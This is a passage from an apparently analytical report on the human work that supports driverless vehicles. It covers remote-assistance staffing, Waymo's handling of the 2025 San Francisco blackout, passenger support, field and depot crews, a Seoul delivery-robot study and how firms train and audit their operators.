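| 10 seconds | 420 | 17 agents busy | 50 agents busy |
| 30 seconds | 140 | 50 agents busy | Queue grows by 160 a minute |
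| 60 seconds | 70 | Queue grows by 30 a minute | Queue grows by 230 a minute |

The German participants took about 36 to 60 seconds, including the time to accept the request. At 60 seconds, the team could not handle even the ordinary load of 100 requests. Waymo's description of exchanges that take "a matter of seconds" suggests something closer to the top row.

The figure of 70 also overstates the number of people available for ordinary requests, because it includes the Event Response Team and not every agent can take every type of request. But not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once, and many requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. The queue also levels off once most of the fleet is waiting, because a waiting car does not need to send the same request again.

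Rules of thumb for staffing leave out these factors. Schwindt and colleagues cite the companies Ottopia and Einride, which assumed ten vehicles per employee. They also cite Goodall's 2020 queueing estimate that fewer than 400 control center staff could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers. The estimate assumes one intervention every 17,847 kilometers, a figure reported for Waymo in 2019. That figure probably counts takeovers by safety drivers during tests, which are far rarer than requests for advice.

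The New York Times reported in 2023 that cars run by Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average in San Francisco. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites this report. CNBC reported that Cruise had confirmed a figure of four to five miles. These rates per mile are thousands of times higher than the one Goodall assumed, and much of the gap must come from what each source counts as an intervention.

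Waymo's vehicles drove over four million miles a week in February 2026, or about 400 miles a minute on average. At Cruise's old rate of one request every 2.5 to 5 miles, they would send 80 to 160 requests a minute. The top of that range exceeds the 140 a minute that 70 agents could answer at 30 seconds each. Waymo's cars may well need help less often than Cruise's did, or its agents may answer faster, but the company has not given the figures needed to tell.

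### Peaks and shared teams

Even a correct average does not show how many agents a company needs at the busiest moment. Hickert and colleagues estimated that number for a demanding task, supervising automated vehicles as they merge on freeways. They used sensor data to reconstruct traffic on Wednesday, August 1, 2018, at 1,097 merge points in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. They counted a merging vehicle as needing a supervisor only if it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds.

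In the simulation of Los Angeles County with a quarter of all vehicles automated, an average of 8 supervisors were busy at once, with a peak of 32. One supervisor for every automated vehicle on the freeway would have meant more than 5,000 people, so supervising only the risky moments cut the staff needed by over 99%. However, a company that hired for the average would have had only a quarter of the supervisors it needed at the peak.

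Vehicles that shared their plans and made room for one another further reduced the number of supervisors needed. With three-quarters of vehicles automated, this cooperation cut the Los Angeles peak from 67 supervisors to 38. Combining the three counties' teams also helped, because supervisors who were free in one county could cover a busy minute in another. Combining teams helped more when the researchers required higher reliability.

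To estimate reliability, they used a standard formula from queueing theory for the share of requests that find every agent busy:

$$P_k = \frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} a^i/i!}$$

Here *a* is the offered load and *k* is the number of agents. The formula assumes that a request goes unanswered if every agent is busy. This suits a merge, where the vehicle cannot wait. A robotaxi that has already stopped can join a queue, but the formula still shows how quickly spare capacity disappears. With 70 agents and a load of 50, about 1 request in 730 arrives when every agent is busy. If an incident occupies ten of those agents, the proportion rises to about 1 in 46.

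Hickert and colleagues' staffing numbers are probably too low for real supervision of merges. They modeled one weekday and left out breaks and the time a person needs between tasks. They also assumed that a supervisor could take control within five seconds, citing studies of drivers who take over inside the car and Cruise's claim that it answered 98% of its remote sessions within three seconds. But a person can answer a session before understanding the scene, and the German participants took longer than five seconds just to accept a request. The more general finding, that the peak can be several times the average, does not depend on the five-second assumption.

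A more serious limit for a robotaxi service is that the formula assumes requests arrive independently. One car's trouble with a parked truck in Phoenix is unrelated to another car's trouble in Los Angeles, so their requests rarely coincide, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power outage affected almost a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. On January 30, Waymo (2026) gave this account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides.

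According to the filing, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections until an agent responded, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or sending them back to the depot.

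Waymo had designed the cars to wait for confirmation, so every delay in the operations center kept a car stopped in the street. This was a cautious design for a single car, but with hundreds of cars it made the agents a bottleneck.

The average rate of crossings does not explain the backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all the crossings took place between noon and the suspension, and each required a confirmation, there would have been only about 20 requests a minute, enough to keep 10 agents busy at 30 seconds each. Either the requests were concentrated in a much shorter period, each took far longer than usual, or few agents were available. The filing does not give the number of requests or of agents on duty.

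Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun set in San Francisco just before 5 p.m. and an unlit signal is harder to see in the dark. Waymo's blog post describes growing congestion and police officers directing traffic by hand, but does not mention nightfall.

Stopped cars could also produce more requests, because a car waiting for an answer blocks the lane and the cars behind it may need help to get around. Stanford CIS, a law school center that studies technology policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. An agent who sees one car at a time cannot easily work out that order, so the job falls to a fleet manager with a map of all the stopped cars.

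Waymo counted 829 vehicles that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo adds that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it cannot be sure the help was necessary without reviewing each one. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse stops with vehicles.

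Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January 9 conference, Waymo would acknowledge only a small number of cases in which its cars had obstructed first responders. The count published three weeks later still omits how long each stop lasted, so readers can't distinguish a three-minute stop from a 40-minute one.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine's route to a working fire. Stopped cars delayed transit vehicles in seven incidents, in one case by 41 minutes.

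Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One staff member's call lasted 53 minutes. The outage brought in about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, so the dispatchers had little time to spare. The city also describes an afternoon in June 2025 when five calls to the hotline got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

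The same staff may have handled both queues, though the filing does not identify who answers the hotline. If so, each stopped car took up their time twice, once through its own request and again through the calls about it.

Reports in the city's records peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because the cars still had to get off the streets. SFMTA cautions that staff did not collect these records to evaluate robotaxis, and that the records cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the outage. The city counts at least four cars that first responders moved, whereas Waymo knows of two.

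#### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two changes to handle surges in requests about dark traffic signals. An internal alert now goes off when these requests suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark. A single mark can remove hundreds of requests, whereas hiring more agents would have raised the team's capacity only a little.

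Either measure would have been useful on the afternoon of December 20, when about five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge. Waymo began bringing cars back at about 3 p.m., but it did so because its own facilities had lost power. The cars were handling the outage at that point, and withdrawing them would have left people without rides. But a fleet manager who knew that the cars might request confirmation at any dark signal could have foreseen that the requests might come all at once.

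Fewer confirmations also mean fewer human checks. Smart Cities Dive quotes Waymo's promise that a software update would let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively." Removing checks has little effect on safety if the agents almost always confirmed what the ADS had already decided, but it trades some safety for traffic flow if they sometimes caught a mistake, such as a car about to ignore a police officer's signal. The share of confirmations in which the agent disagreed would help show which is the case, but Waymo's filing does not include it.

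The changes also address only one cause. An earthquake could damage roads, start fires and bring down phone networks at once, and the cars would then need help with more than traffic lights. Extra agents cannot help if they cannot connect to the cars. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood, and Cruise blamed a wireless network overloaded by a music festival. Marking a blackout on Waymo's map also works only if the update reaches the cars. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city's emergency services.

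## Passenger support, field crews and depot staff

A robotaxi that needs no help with driving still needs people to wake a sleeping passenger, close a door left ajar and clean the back seat. Passenger support staff, field crews and depot workers do these jobs, and each group passes on the problems it cannot solve. The table combines practices from several companies, so any one company may not follow every row.

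| Problem | What starts the intervention | Who acts first | When someone else takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger does not respond | The trip ends and nobody gets out | Support staff speak through the car's speakers and check the cabin cameras | They call 911 if the passenger still does not respond |
| A passenger is frightened or confused | The passenger presses a button, or the car detects something like an open seat belt | Support staff explain or advise | An agent guides the ADS if the car has to do something different |
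| The car hits someone | The car or a person reports the impact | An agent calls 911 | Police take charge when they arrive |
| A door is ajar or the battery is flat | The car cannot leave | A passer-by or a paid gig worker shuts the door | A tow truck collects a car that still cannot move |
| The cabin is dirty | A passenger reports it, or staff see it on camera | Support staff send the car to the depot | A cleaner deals with anything unpleasant |
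| The car needs charging | The car returns to the depot | A depot worker charges and checks it | Mechanics take over faults that a simple fix does not clear |

### Calls to and from passengers

When a hailstorm hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's robotaxis pulled over by themselves. One of the company's remote assistance workers, whom the business news site KrASIA calls Yu Fei to protect her identity, monitored them on her screen. For several hours she checked that each car had stopped safely and telephoned the passengers still inside, who needed someone to tell them what was going on.

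Pony.ai's agents handle passenger calls as well as requests from the cars. One of them, Lan Zhi, may phone a passenger about an unfastened seat belt, contact another about forgotten earphones, and then guide a car away from a road that a traffic officer has closed. Schrank and colleagues advised against combining these tasks after their workstation experiment, because passenger calls compete for the agent's attention.

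Having the same person support passengers and guide cars remotely can save time when a problem concerns both the passenger and the car. A passenger in Guangzhou arrived in heavy rain and wanted to get out closer to a shopping mall, but could no longer change the destination using the car's controls. The passenger pressed the customer service button, and an agent, Guo Wei, sent the car guidance for a short detour. With separate teams, the support worker would have had to pass the request to an agent while the car waited at the curb.

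Sometimes a passenger only needs an explanation. Yu took a call from an angry rider and realized the person was frightened. It was their first driverless ride, and the car had made a U-turn in fast traffic. KrASIA describes the maneuver as routine, so there was probably no fault for an engineer to fix.

The cars need help with driving less often than before. Another agent, Song Yun, says robotaxis used to stop behind parked vehicles and wait for guidance, but can now usually drive around them on their own. Yu, who joined in 2024, spends much of her day asking riders to fasten seat belts, close doors properly and leave safety equipment alone. KrASIA also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that each remote worker will support 26 vehicles by 2035, up from six now. Passenger calls could make this hard to achieve, because riders need reminders about doors and seat belts however well the car drives.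 An expanding company also carries many first-time riders. After pop concerts in Guangzhou in 2026, some of them called to ask where to put their luggage or what to expect from a car without a driver.

These accounts come from five people who still work for Pony.ai, three of whom have become team leaders. The company supplied a photograph for the article and may also have chosen the interviewees. Their descriptions of ordinary calls are believable, but former employees might have said more about calls that went badly.

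### When a passenger does not respond

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride home from a party in Los Angeles. A support worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. When firefighters opened the door, the trip had been over for nearly an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

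A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger, but remote staff can only talk, look at the cabin video and, if they get no response, follow company rules that often require a 911 call. In Austin, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the caller cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing. The city recorded 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said that only about 3% of such calls, which would be about three people, ended with a trip to the hospital.

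Such calls are probably rare compared with the number of rides. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week across four states. If Austin had even 1% of that number each week, there would have been about one call for every 1,800 trips. Companies do not publish figures on sleeping riders, and San Francisco officials did not give reporters theirs, but Austin officials said at a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

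A support worker who cannot see whether a passenger is breathing is right to call 911, even if 97 out of 100 such passengers turn out to be fine. But the city pays for the response, and Patterson told the Austin City Council that the calls tie up crews who may be needed elsewhere. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, argues that companies have less incentive to solve a problem when somebody else takes responsibility for it. A company could give its staff a clearer view of the passenger's breathing, or send its own field crew to knock on the window when the passenger is clearly asleep.

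Kasendar's case also raises the opposite concern, that help may come too late. Nearly an hour would have been far too long if he had been having a heart attack. The article does not give the time of the 911 call, so it is unclear whether the support worker waited too long to call or the firefighters were slow to arrive. Kasendar was pleased with how Waymo handled the incident and said he was now more likely to use the service.

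Staff can also step in before a passenger asks for help. In December 2025, a woman on her way to a San Francisco hospital gave birth in a Waymo. The car detected "unusual activity," and a support worker called her and then 911. Zoox passengers can call for help with an emergency button above their seats, the screen or the app. If a passenger is unconscious, the company depends on its sensors, its cameras and staff who check on passengers.

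### Police, firefighters and the Santa Monica collision

After a collision, a driver is expected to stop, get help and wait for the police. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, the car and a remote agent in Michigan shared these duties. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. The girl fell, got up and walked to the curb, and she did not need an ambulance. The agent called 911 and directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

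The agent in Michigan could call for help but could not check the girl's injuries in person. If she had been unable to get up, people on the street would have had to look after her until an ambulance arrived. The NTSB does not say how soon the agent called, or whether the agent spoke to anyone at the scene.

Moving a car after a collision can be dangerous. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. An agent who directs a car to the curb therefore needs to know that nobody is under it or close beside it. The decision was easier in Santa Monica because the girl had walked away from the car.

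Firefighters and police officers often encounter a robotaxi without having called the company that operates it. The Los Angeles Times reports that in early July 2026, NHTSA wrote to operators that some cars had driven through emergency scenes, ignored flares and cones, and obstructed ambulances. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants all companies to use the same procedure for immobilizing a car, opening its doors and contacting company staff. He points out that a crew with four minutes to reach an emergency cannot look up which company's car is in the way.

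Emergency responders need more than a phone number. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo kept the city's dispatchers on hold. A standard procedure would help most if it let a fire crew move or secure the car without speaking to anyone.

### Getting a stuck car moving

A Waymo will not leave if a door is slightly open, and a remote worker cannot close it. The car may first play a loudspeaker message asking anyone nearby to shut the door, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. If nobody does, Waymo can send someone through Honk, an app for towing and roadside help. One Los Angeles towing company receives up to three requests a week to close a door or tow a car with a dead battery, according to Washington Post interviews with tow operators that Jacobs cites in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*.

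The operators earn about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. Evangelica Cuevas, who runs a towing company, said that finding the car can take anywhere from 10 minutes to an hour, which Jalopnik attributes to Waymo not sharing exact locations. A worker who searches for an hour to close a door earns at most $24, before paying for fuel. Towing Waymo's all-wheel-drive cars requires a flatbed truck, which usually costs more to hire than Waymo pays.

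Waymo called the door problems "not too common" and said it was teaching riders to close doors, according to Fortune (2026). The problems may well be uncommon, but each one can still block a street until someone finds the car. Sharing a more precise location would be an easy way to help the city and the tow operator, unless Waymo has a security reason for withholding it.

Traffic can also create work for field crews. The A.V. Club's *Read This* reports that gridlock in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, drained the batteries of several Waymo cars and left them stranded in the street. An agent can suggest a path around an obstacle but cannot get a car with a flat battery moving again.

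### Cleaning, charging and returning to service

Because no driver is there to see a spill, Waymo charges riders less if they report it themselves. The cleaning fee is $50 if the rider reports the mess and $100 if the next passenger finds it first. Tesla charges $50 for moderate messes and $150 for smoking or for what it calls biowaste. Waymo's support staff can also check the cabin on camera. One frequent rider in Los Angeles realized that she had stepped in dog feces just before her car arrived. She pressed the call button, staff told her that the car would go to the depot after her trip, and she paid no fee.

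What happens at a depot is harder to establish. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026), Reist interviewed a "robotaxi handler" on July 17, 2026, for Bay Area Current, a San Francisco publication openly hostile to Waymo. The handler worked at several depots in the city for the contractor Transdev. Neither Transdev nor Waymo commented on the interview, according to *The People Maintaining Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Being Treated Horribly, Insider Claims* (Wilkins, 2026). The interview is therefore one anonymous person's testimony, though much of it concerns tasks that person did every day.

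In *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, Guillaud (2026) relays a robotaxi handler's description of the job. While a car charges, the handler cleans its sensors, copies its recorded data to external storage and checks that any software updates have downloaded. A work phone lists the car's faults and lets the handler send a few commands, such as one that stops the spinning laser sensors for cleaning. The usual remedy for a fault is to switch the car off and turn it back on 30 minutes later. For a fault called "move vehicle," the handler rolls the car forward a few centimeters. Mechanics at another workshop deal with more serious faults. When the car is ready, the handler puts it back into automatic mode, and it leaves to find passengers.

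Jalopnik reports that handlers pass the worst messes to a separate cleaner, including a pair of pig heads that a passenger had left on the back seat. The handler also said that nobody really reviews the cabin footage. This is consistent with Waymo's description of camera checks, because staff may look at a cabin when a car or passenger prompts them and still not watch most of the recordings.

In the interview, the worker described traffic jams at the depots, where cars arriving and leaving block one another and each waits for the others to move. According to the worker, Transdev and Waymo discourage handlers from intervening because the cars should learn to clear the jams themselves. Some Chinese companies gave their safety drivers a similar reason for delaying a takeover. At the depots, handlers still intervene when about 50 cars are stuck and neighbors are shouting. They get into a car,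 press several buttons to disengage the ADS and enter a reason. If the Wi-Fi is poor, they must first connect their phone to the car directly.

If this account is accurate, the depot depends on interventions that its own policy discourages. Managers could see the entries in the system and still underestimate the problem, because handlers tolerate many jams before they touch a car. Handlers, who earn $29 an hour, also find out which depot they will work at only two hours before a shift, so they have less chance to learn each site's bottlenecks.

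The worker is less reliable about what happens outside the depot. The worker claimed that an operator in the Philippines can take control of a car in an emergency, but Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its agents do not drive. The worker also recalled a fire at which the police could not move a Waymo because remote staff struggled to connect to it. According to the worker, the disengage button in the car does nothing until a software command releases the controls. An Austin police officer did drive a Waymo out of an ambulance's way, so emergency crews can take over at least sometimes. Dwiggins would want to know whether they can do so when the connection fails.

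### "Staged autonomy" on Seoul's sidewalks

Robotaxi companies keep visitors out of most of these workplaces, but a delivery robot's helpers work in public. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two districts of Seoul, one a business district and the other a mix of homes, shops and offices. Robots had been running in both for at least 18 months. The researchers walked alongside the robots, took notes, photographs and video, and interviewed field operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses. They also spoke briefly with more than 30 people who shared the streets with the robots, including couriers, sanitation workers and residents.

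Field operators followed the robots with smartphones and controllers, changing routes, adjusting speeds and fixing faults. They also drove the robots to their waiting places each morning and hid from customers. Meanwhile, large signs at the docking stations advertised "autonomous driving." Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy," which they define as "a performance of technological self-sufficiency maintained through invisible human labor."

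The term covers both the help and its concealment, which need not go together. An operator who walked beside the robot in a company jacket would help just as much, but customers would get a more accurate idea of what the robot could do alone. The amount of help may also have varied from day to day. A building manager told the researchers that when he saw a young man following a robot, he knew it was a test day. This suggests that robots sometimes ran without anyone close behind, although the study describes operators as following them throughout their routes.

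The robots also shifted work to shop staff, and one worker alone at a counter could not keep up. A human courier loads an order onto the motorcycle, hanging drinks from the handlebars if necessary. With a robot, shop staff had to enter a preparation time, watch for its arrival, carry the food outside and load it. They then confirmed the delivery in an app separate from their ordinary sales system. If an order did not fit, they divided it between robots, using an "SOS" function to call for another one. If they were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping, and then someone telephoned.

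Shops had some reasons to accept this. They liked the publicity, and some owners knew the robot company's employees as regular customers. Owners could also refuse robot orders when they were busy, and some did.

People on the sidewalk also helped the robots, mostly by moving out of their way. The robots honked or played a recorded request when a person blocked them, but quietly went around dogs, signs and boxes. Couriers and other street workers learned the robots' routines and cleared obstacles before the robots arrived. One driver moved his cart aside at lunchtime because he knew two robots would come past together.

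Cheon and Shin's evidence for these kinds of help is strong because they watched the work and asked people about it. Their evidence is weaker on how much help a typical delivery needed, since they spent two weeks in districts that the government supported as showcases. A service with less publicity value might employ fewer operators or fail sooner.

The example of the hidden follower does not apply well to robotaxis. A person can keep up with a sidewalk robot on foot, but a robotaxi drives at the speed of traffic, and at most companies its remote staff could not take the controls in the same way. Those companies also describe their remote staff publicly, although it is harder to find out how often the staff help.

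The transfer of work to outsiders applies much better to robotaxis. A passer-by who shuts a Waymo's door, or the next passenger who reports a spill, does a small job that a taxi driver used to do. Firefighters who wake a sleeping rider do a larger one. But the Seoul shops had agreed to take part and could turn off robot orders at lunchtime, whereas a fire department cannot decline a call about someone who may have stopped breathing.

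### Drivers who answer for an automated dispatcher

At Shucle, a Korean shared-ride service operated by Hyundai, people drive the vehicles, but software groups the passengers, sets the pickup order and chooses the route. This makes it useful for studying passenger support separately from automated driving. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 Shucle drivers for 40 to 60 minutes each. The drivers, five in Sejong and 11 in Paju, had been in the job for 15 months on average. The interviews took place 18 to 22 months after the service began in each city, when the drivers had settled into routines.

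Passengers on a shared ride often dislike a decision that makes sense for the group. A detour to collect someone else may save the service a vehicle but make the person already on board late. Sohn and colleagues identify four practices that drivers use to manage this tension. They call this "frontstage mediation work" because drivers do it in front of passengers, who cannot see the reasons for the software's decisions.

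Drivers first try to anticipate trouble. When a detour appears on the screen, one driver starts watching the passenger in the rearview mirror. Nobody else can see this work, since the driver has not yet spoken or intervened.

If the passenger becomes annoyed, drivers absorb the frustration. One apologizes as if personally late, believing that the passenger will otherwise delete the app.

Drivers also have to explain the software's decision to passengers. They have little training in how the software works and cannot see why it made the decision, so they offer a plausible guess, such as that another passenger has joined or that the route is the most efficient overall. This may calm the passenger even if it is wrong.

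Finally, some drivers change how they carry out a decision, by taking shortcuts or letting people out near an official stop. One admitted to speeding after a delay, which shows that keeping passengers happy can conflict with safety. The system may record the changed route or stop but not the reason, so a driver who was trying to help can look like one who ignored instructions.

Passengers' ratings count toward drivers' evaluations, which gives drivers a strong reason to do all this. When their efforts work, the passenger does not complain, so the company has no sign that the software's decision caused a problem. Sohn and colleagues see this as a lost chance to improve the system, but they oppose turning the work into another set of performance measures.

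The study relies on the drivers' own accounts. The researchers did not report riding along or interviewing passengers, so they cannot show whether an explanation calmed anyone. On-site managers helped recruit some of the drivers, and the interviews came from a broader project on how software manages workers, whose focus may have drawn attention to conflicts with the system. Even so, drivers have little reason to invent unflattering details such as speeding.

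The main finding applies to robotaxis because the software can upset a passenger even when it is working correctly. Yu's caller at Pony.ai had experienced a normal U-turn, but somebody still had to listen and explain. Unless the company's software shows the reason for a maneuver, a remote worker may also have to guess it, as the Shucle drivers did. A confident wrong explanation could be worse in a robotaxi if it persuades a passenger to ignore a real fault.

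Support workers in an office find it much harder than drivers do to anticipate passengers' problems. A driver with a few people on board can notice someone getting restless, but a support worker usually learns of it when the passenger presses a button or the car detects something unusual. Robotaxi passengers generally do not share their ride with strangers, though, so they are less often annoyed by detours.

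Remote staff also have less freedom to depart from a decision, which is mostly an advantage. They cannot speed to make up for a delay. Guo arranged the short detour in the rain through the company's system, whereas a Shucle driver might have stopped near the mall unofficially. The car's software still determined how it drove there, and Pony.ai could keep a record of the request. If many passengers asked for the same detour, the company could move the drop-off point.

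## How firms train, measure and learn from their operators

A company decides who may intervene, trains those people, records what they do and judges how well they did it. Some of what it learns reaches engineers and managers, who can change the software or the rules. For Pony.ai to move a drop-off point because its agents kept arranging the same detour, for example, someone would first have to record the detours, notice the pattern and tell a person who could change the map. Most lessons from interventions require similar steps.

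The seven letters to Senator Markey are the fullest public account of how companies train, measure and learn from their operators, although a company may have good rules that it did not mention in its letter.

### Who may answer a request

Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request. New agents attend lectures on how the ADS works, watch experienced colleagues, practice on playbacks of real events and then use the live tools under supervision. An instructor evaluates them at each level, and they must pass a test for each type of request before answering live requests of that type. Agents' accounts give them access only to the features they have qualified to use, and agents cannot access the system that controls these permissions. For example, an agent who is qualified to judge whether a cabin is clean cannot suggest a path around roadworks without also qualifying for that task.

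Companies look for different people to train, and seem to disagree about whether the job mainly requires a good driver or someone who understands the technology. Tesla prefers candidates who have worked in ride-hailing or other jobs inside vehicles. May Mobility requires experience in remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a field related to automated vehicles, which is closer to the German rule that agents need an engineering qualification. Waymo tests applicants for color blindness and spatial recognition, which is sensible because they will read traffic scenes on a screen.

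Motional is the only company to give the total length of its training, about 60 days. Its trainees spend that time in a classroom, on a closed course and on the job, with a supervisor watching them. May Mobility starts with a bootcamp of several days. Its trainees must then pass tests of their knowledge and their performance in simulations before they assist a live vehicle, at first away from public roads. None of the companies gives the share of trainees who fail, a figure that would help show how demanding the tests are.

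Training also goes out of date. Waymo recertifies its agents every six months, while Zoox retrains its staff when it changes their tools or expands the service area. Retraining after such changes makes sense because a new district can suddenly make an agent's experience less useful. A fixed interval helps catch bad habits that develop slowly. Zoox does not mention retraining staff after ADS updates, although Chinese safety drivers found that updates could undo much of what they had learned about a car.

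### Shifts, breaks and fatigue

Four of the companies gave the senator working hours for their agents.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | What a tired agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation; lengths not given | Report fatigue and take time off, with protection from retaliation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, and 30 for lunch | Stop at once, without discipline |
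| Tesla | Typically 8.5 hours, including breaks | Two of 15 minutes, and 30 for lunch; more if the team lead approves | Report symptoms and stop |
| Waymo | 9 hours in the examples given | Not fixed in the letter; agents can log out when they need to | Log out, so that the software gives the work to someone else |

Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four a week, for an average of 42 hours. Two long shifts cover a day with fewer handovers than three short ones, and staff get more days off. But the end of a 12-hour night shift is a bad time to judge an unusual road closure. Time at the workstation without a break may matter more than shift length, but Aurora does not report it. May Mobility limits this to 75 minutes, which is the clearest rule in the letters. The shuttle attendants in Linköping became measurably sleepier within 50 minutes, although they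 were watching a vehicle continuously rather than answering requests.

Waymo lets agents decide when they need a rest. This suits a job made up of short, separate tasks, because the software can give the next request to somebody else. But it relies on agents to notice their own fatigue, which the Swedish attendants may not have done reliably. May Mobility's agents fill in a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. An agent who expects to lose a day's pay has a reason to claim to be rested, and the company does not mention whether it pays those it sends home.

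Tesla's rules could more directly discourage agents from being honest about fatigue. Agents who report symptoms don't have to continue, but "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and may get an agent fired. Tired agents' willingness to speak up will depend on how team leads have treated others who did.

### What companies record, and how they judge it

All seven companies wrote that they log their agents' work. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility adds every proposal from an agent to the vehicle's log, creates tickets for later review and records agents' screens throughout their shifts. After a session ends, it does not keep the raw data that the vehicle streamed to the agent.

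The screen recording may therefore be the best evidence of what the agent saw. A reviewer who judges an answer from the car's stored images may see a sharper picture than the agent did, and may blame the agent for missing something that was not visible on the agent's screen. Knowing how the event ended adds to this risk, since a stop arm is easier to spot for someone who already knows that the car drove past it.

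Companies then use the records to measure performance. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and its team leads use a sample of events in monthly coaching sessions. Motional measures whether the agent completed the interaction successfully and how long it took to connect and resolve the request. Tesla's team leads audit randomly chosen cases to see whether the agent took the right action. May Mobility's managers query a database of interactions and also watch agents live.

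Time is easy to measure because the software already records it. Correctness is much harder because someone has to establish what the right answer was. "Successful completion" could mislead if it only means that the car drove on, because it would then include the wrong answer in Austin.

None of the letters gives an error rate. The companies are much more precise about drug tests, partly because the senator asked about intoxication but not about how often agents give wrong answers. Waymo tests 45% of its agents at random every three months, so about 91% would be tested at least once in a year if each draw is independent.

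#### Does speed compete with care?

No letter describes a time limit for agents or a penalty for slowness. Still, an agent whose team lead discusses handling time every month will probably try to reduce it, and people who hurry a judgment tend to make more mistakes. Slow answers can also cause harm, as they did when cars waited at San Francisco's dark traffic signals. Companies therefore have good reason to measure time, but they should allow more of it when a mistake could be serious, as with a stopped school bus, than for a cabin check, where a few extra seconds usually help little. Waymo already separates requests by type for certification, so it could set different time expectations for each type, though its letter does not mention doing so.

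Comparing agents by handling time and correctness can also mislead because an agent who replies quickly will answer some easy requests that Waymo's ADS would soon have resolved by itself. The ADS will resolve many of these before a slower agent replies, so the requests that agent answers will be harder on average. The quick agent could therefore look faster and more accurate without being any better at the job.

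Random audits also check too few answers to measure one agent's error rate well. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent answers 200 requests in a shift and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which means one mistake every five shifts. Reviewers who check 2% of the answers would find one mistake every 250 shifts, or about one per working year. If the company has 70 agents on duty around the clock in three shifts, the same audit would find about 25 mistakes a month across all of them, enough to estimate the overall error rate and see which kinds of request cause trouble.

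To find more of the dangerous mistakes, reviewers would have to choose cases that look suspicious. They could start with those in which the agent contradicted the ADS's estimate or answered a difficult question unusually fast. Some companies do select cases. Tesla reviews remote assistance data when it analyzes particular failures, and May Mobility searches its database for sessions that an agent could have handled better.

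A company can also use measurements to adjust its agents' workload without requiring them to answer faster. Zoox monitors in real time how busy the staff at each of its centers are. If they are overloaded, it can bring in more staff, transfer sessions to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

### What happens after a mistake

Waymo imposes what it calls "instant decertification for mistakes" and requires agents to complete remedial training before returning to live work. Tesla also takes agents off duty for coaching if an audit reveals a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility builds a simulation of the event for training and counsels the agent individually. It dismisses agents whose problems persist despite repeated correction.

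Acting this quickly makes sense because an agent who misunderstands a signal may give the same wrong answer to another car an hour later. Retraining also costs the company less than losing someone with experience. Ordinary drivers seldom get corrected, so they can misread the same sign for years unless they crash or the police stop them.

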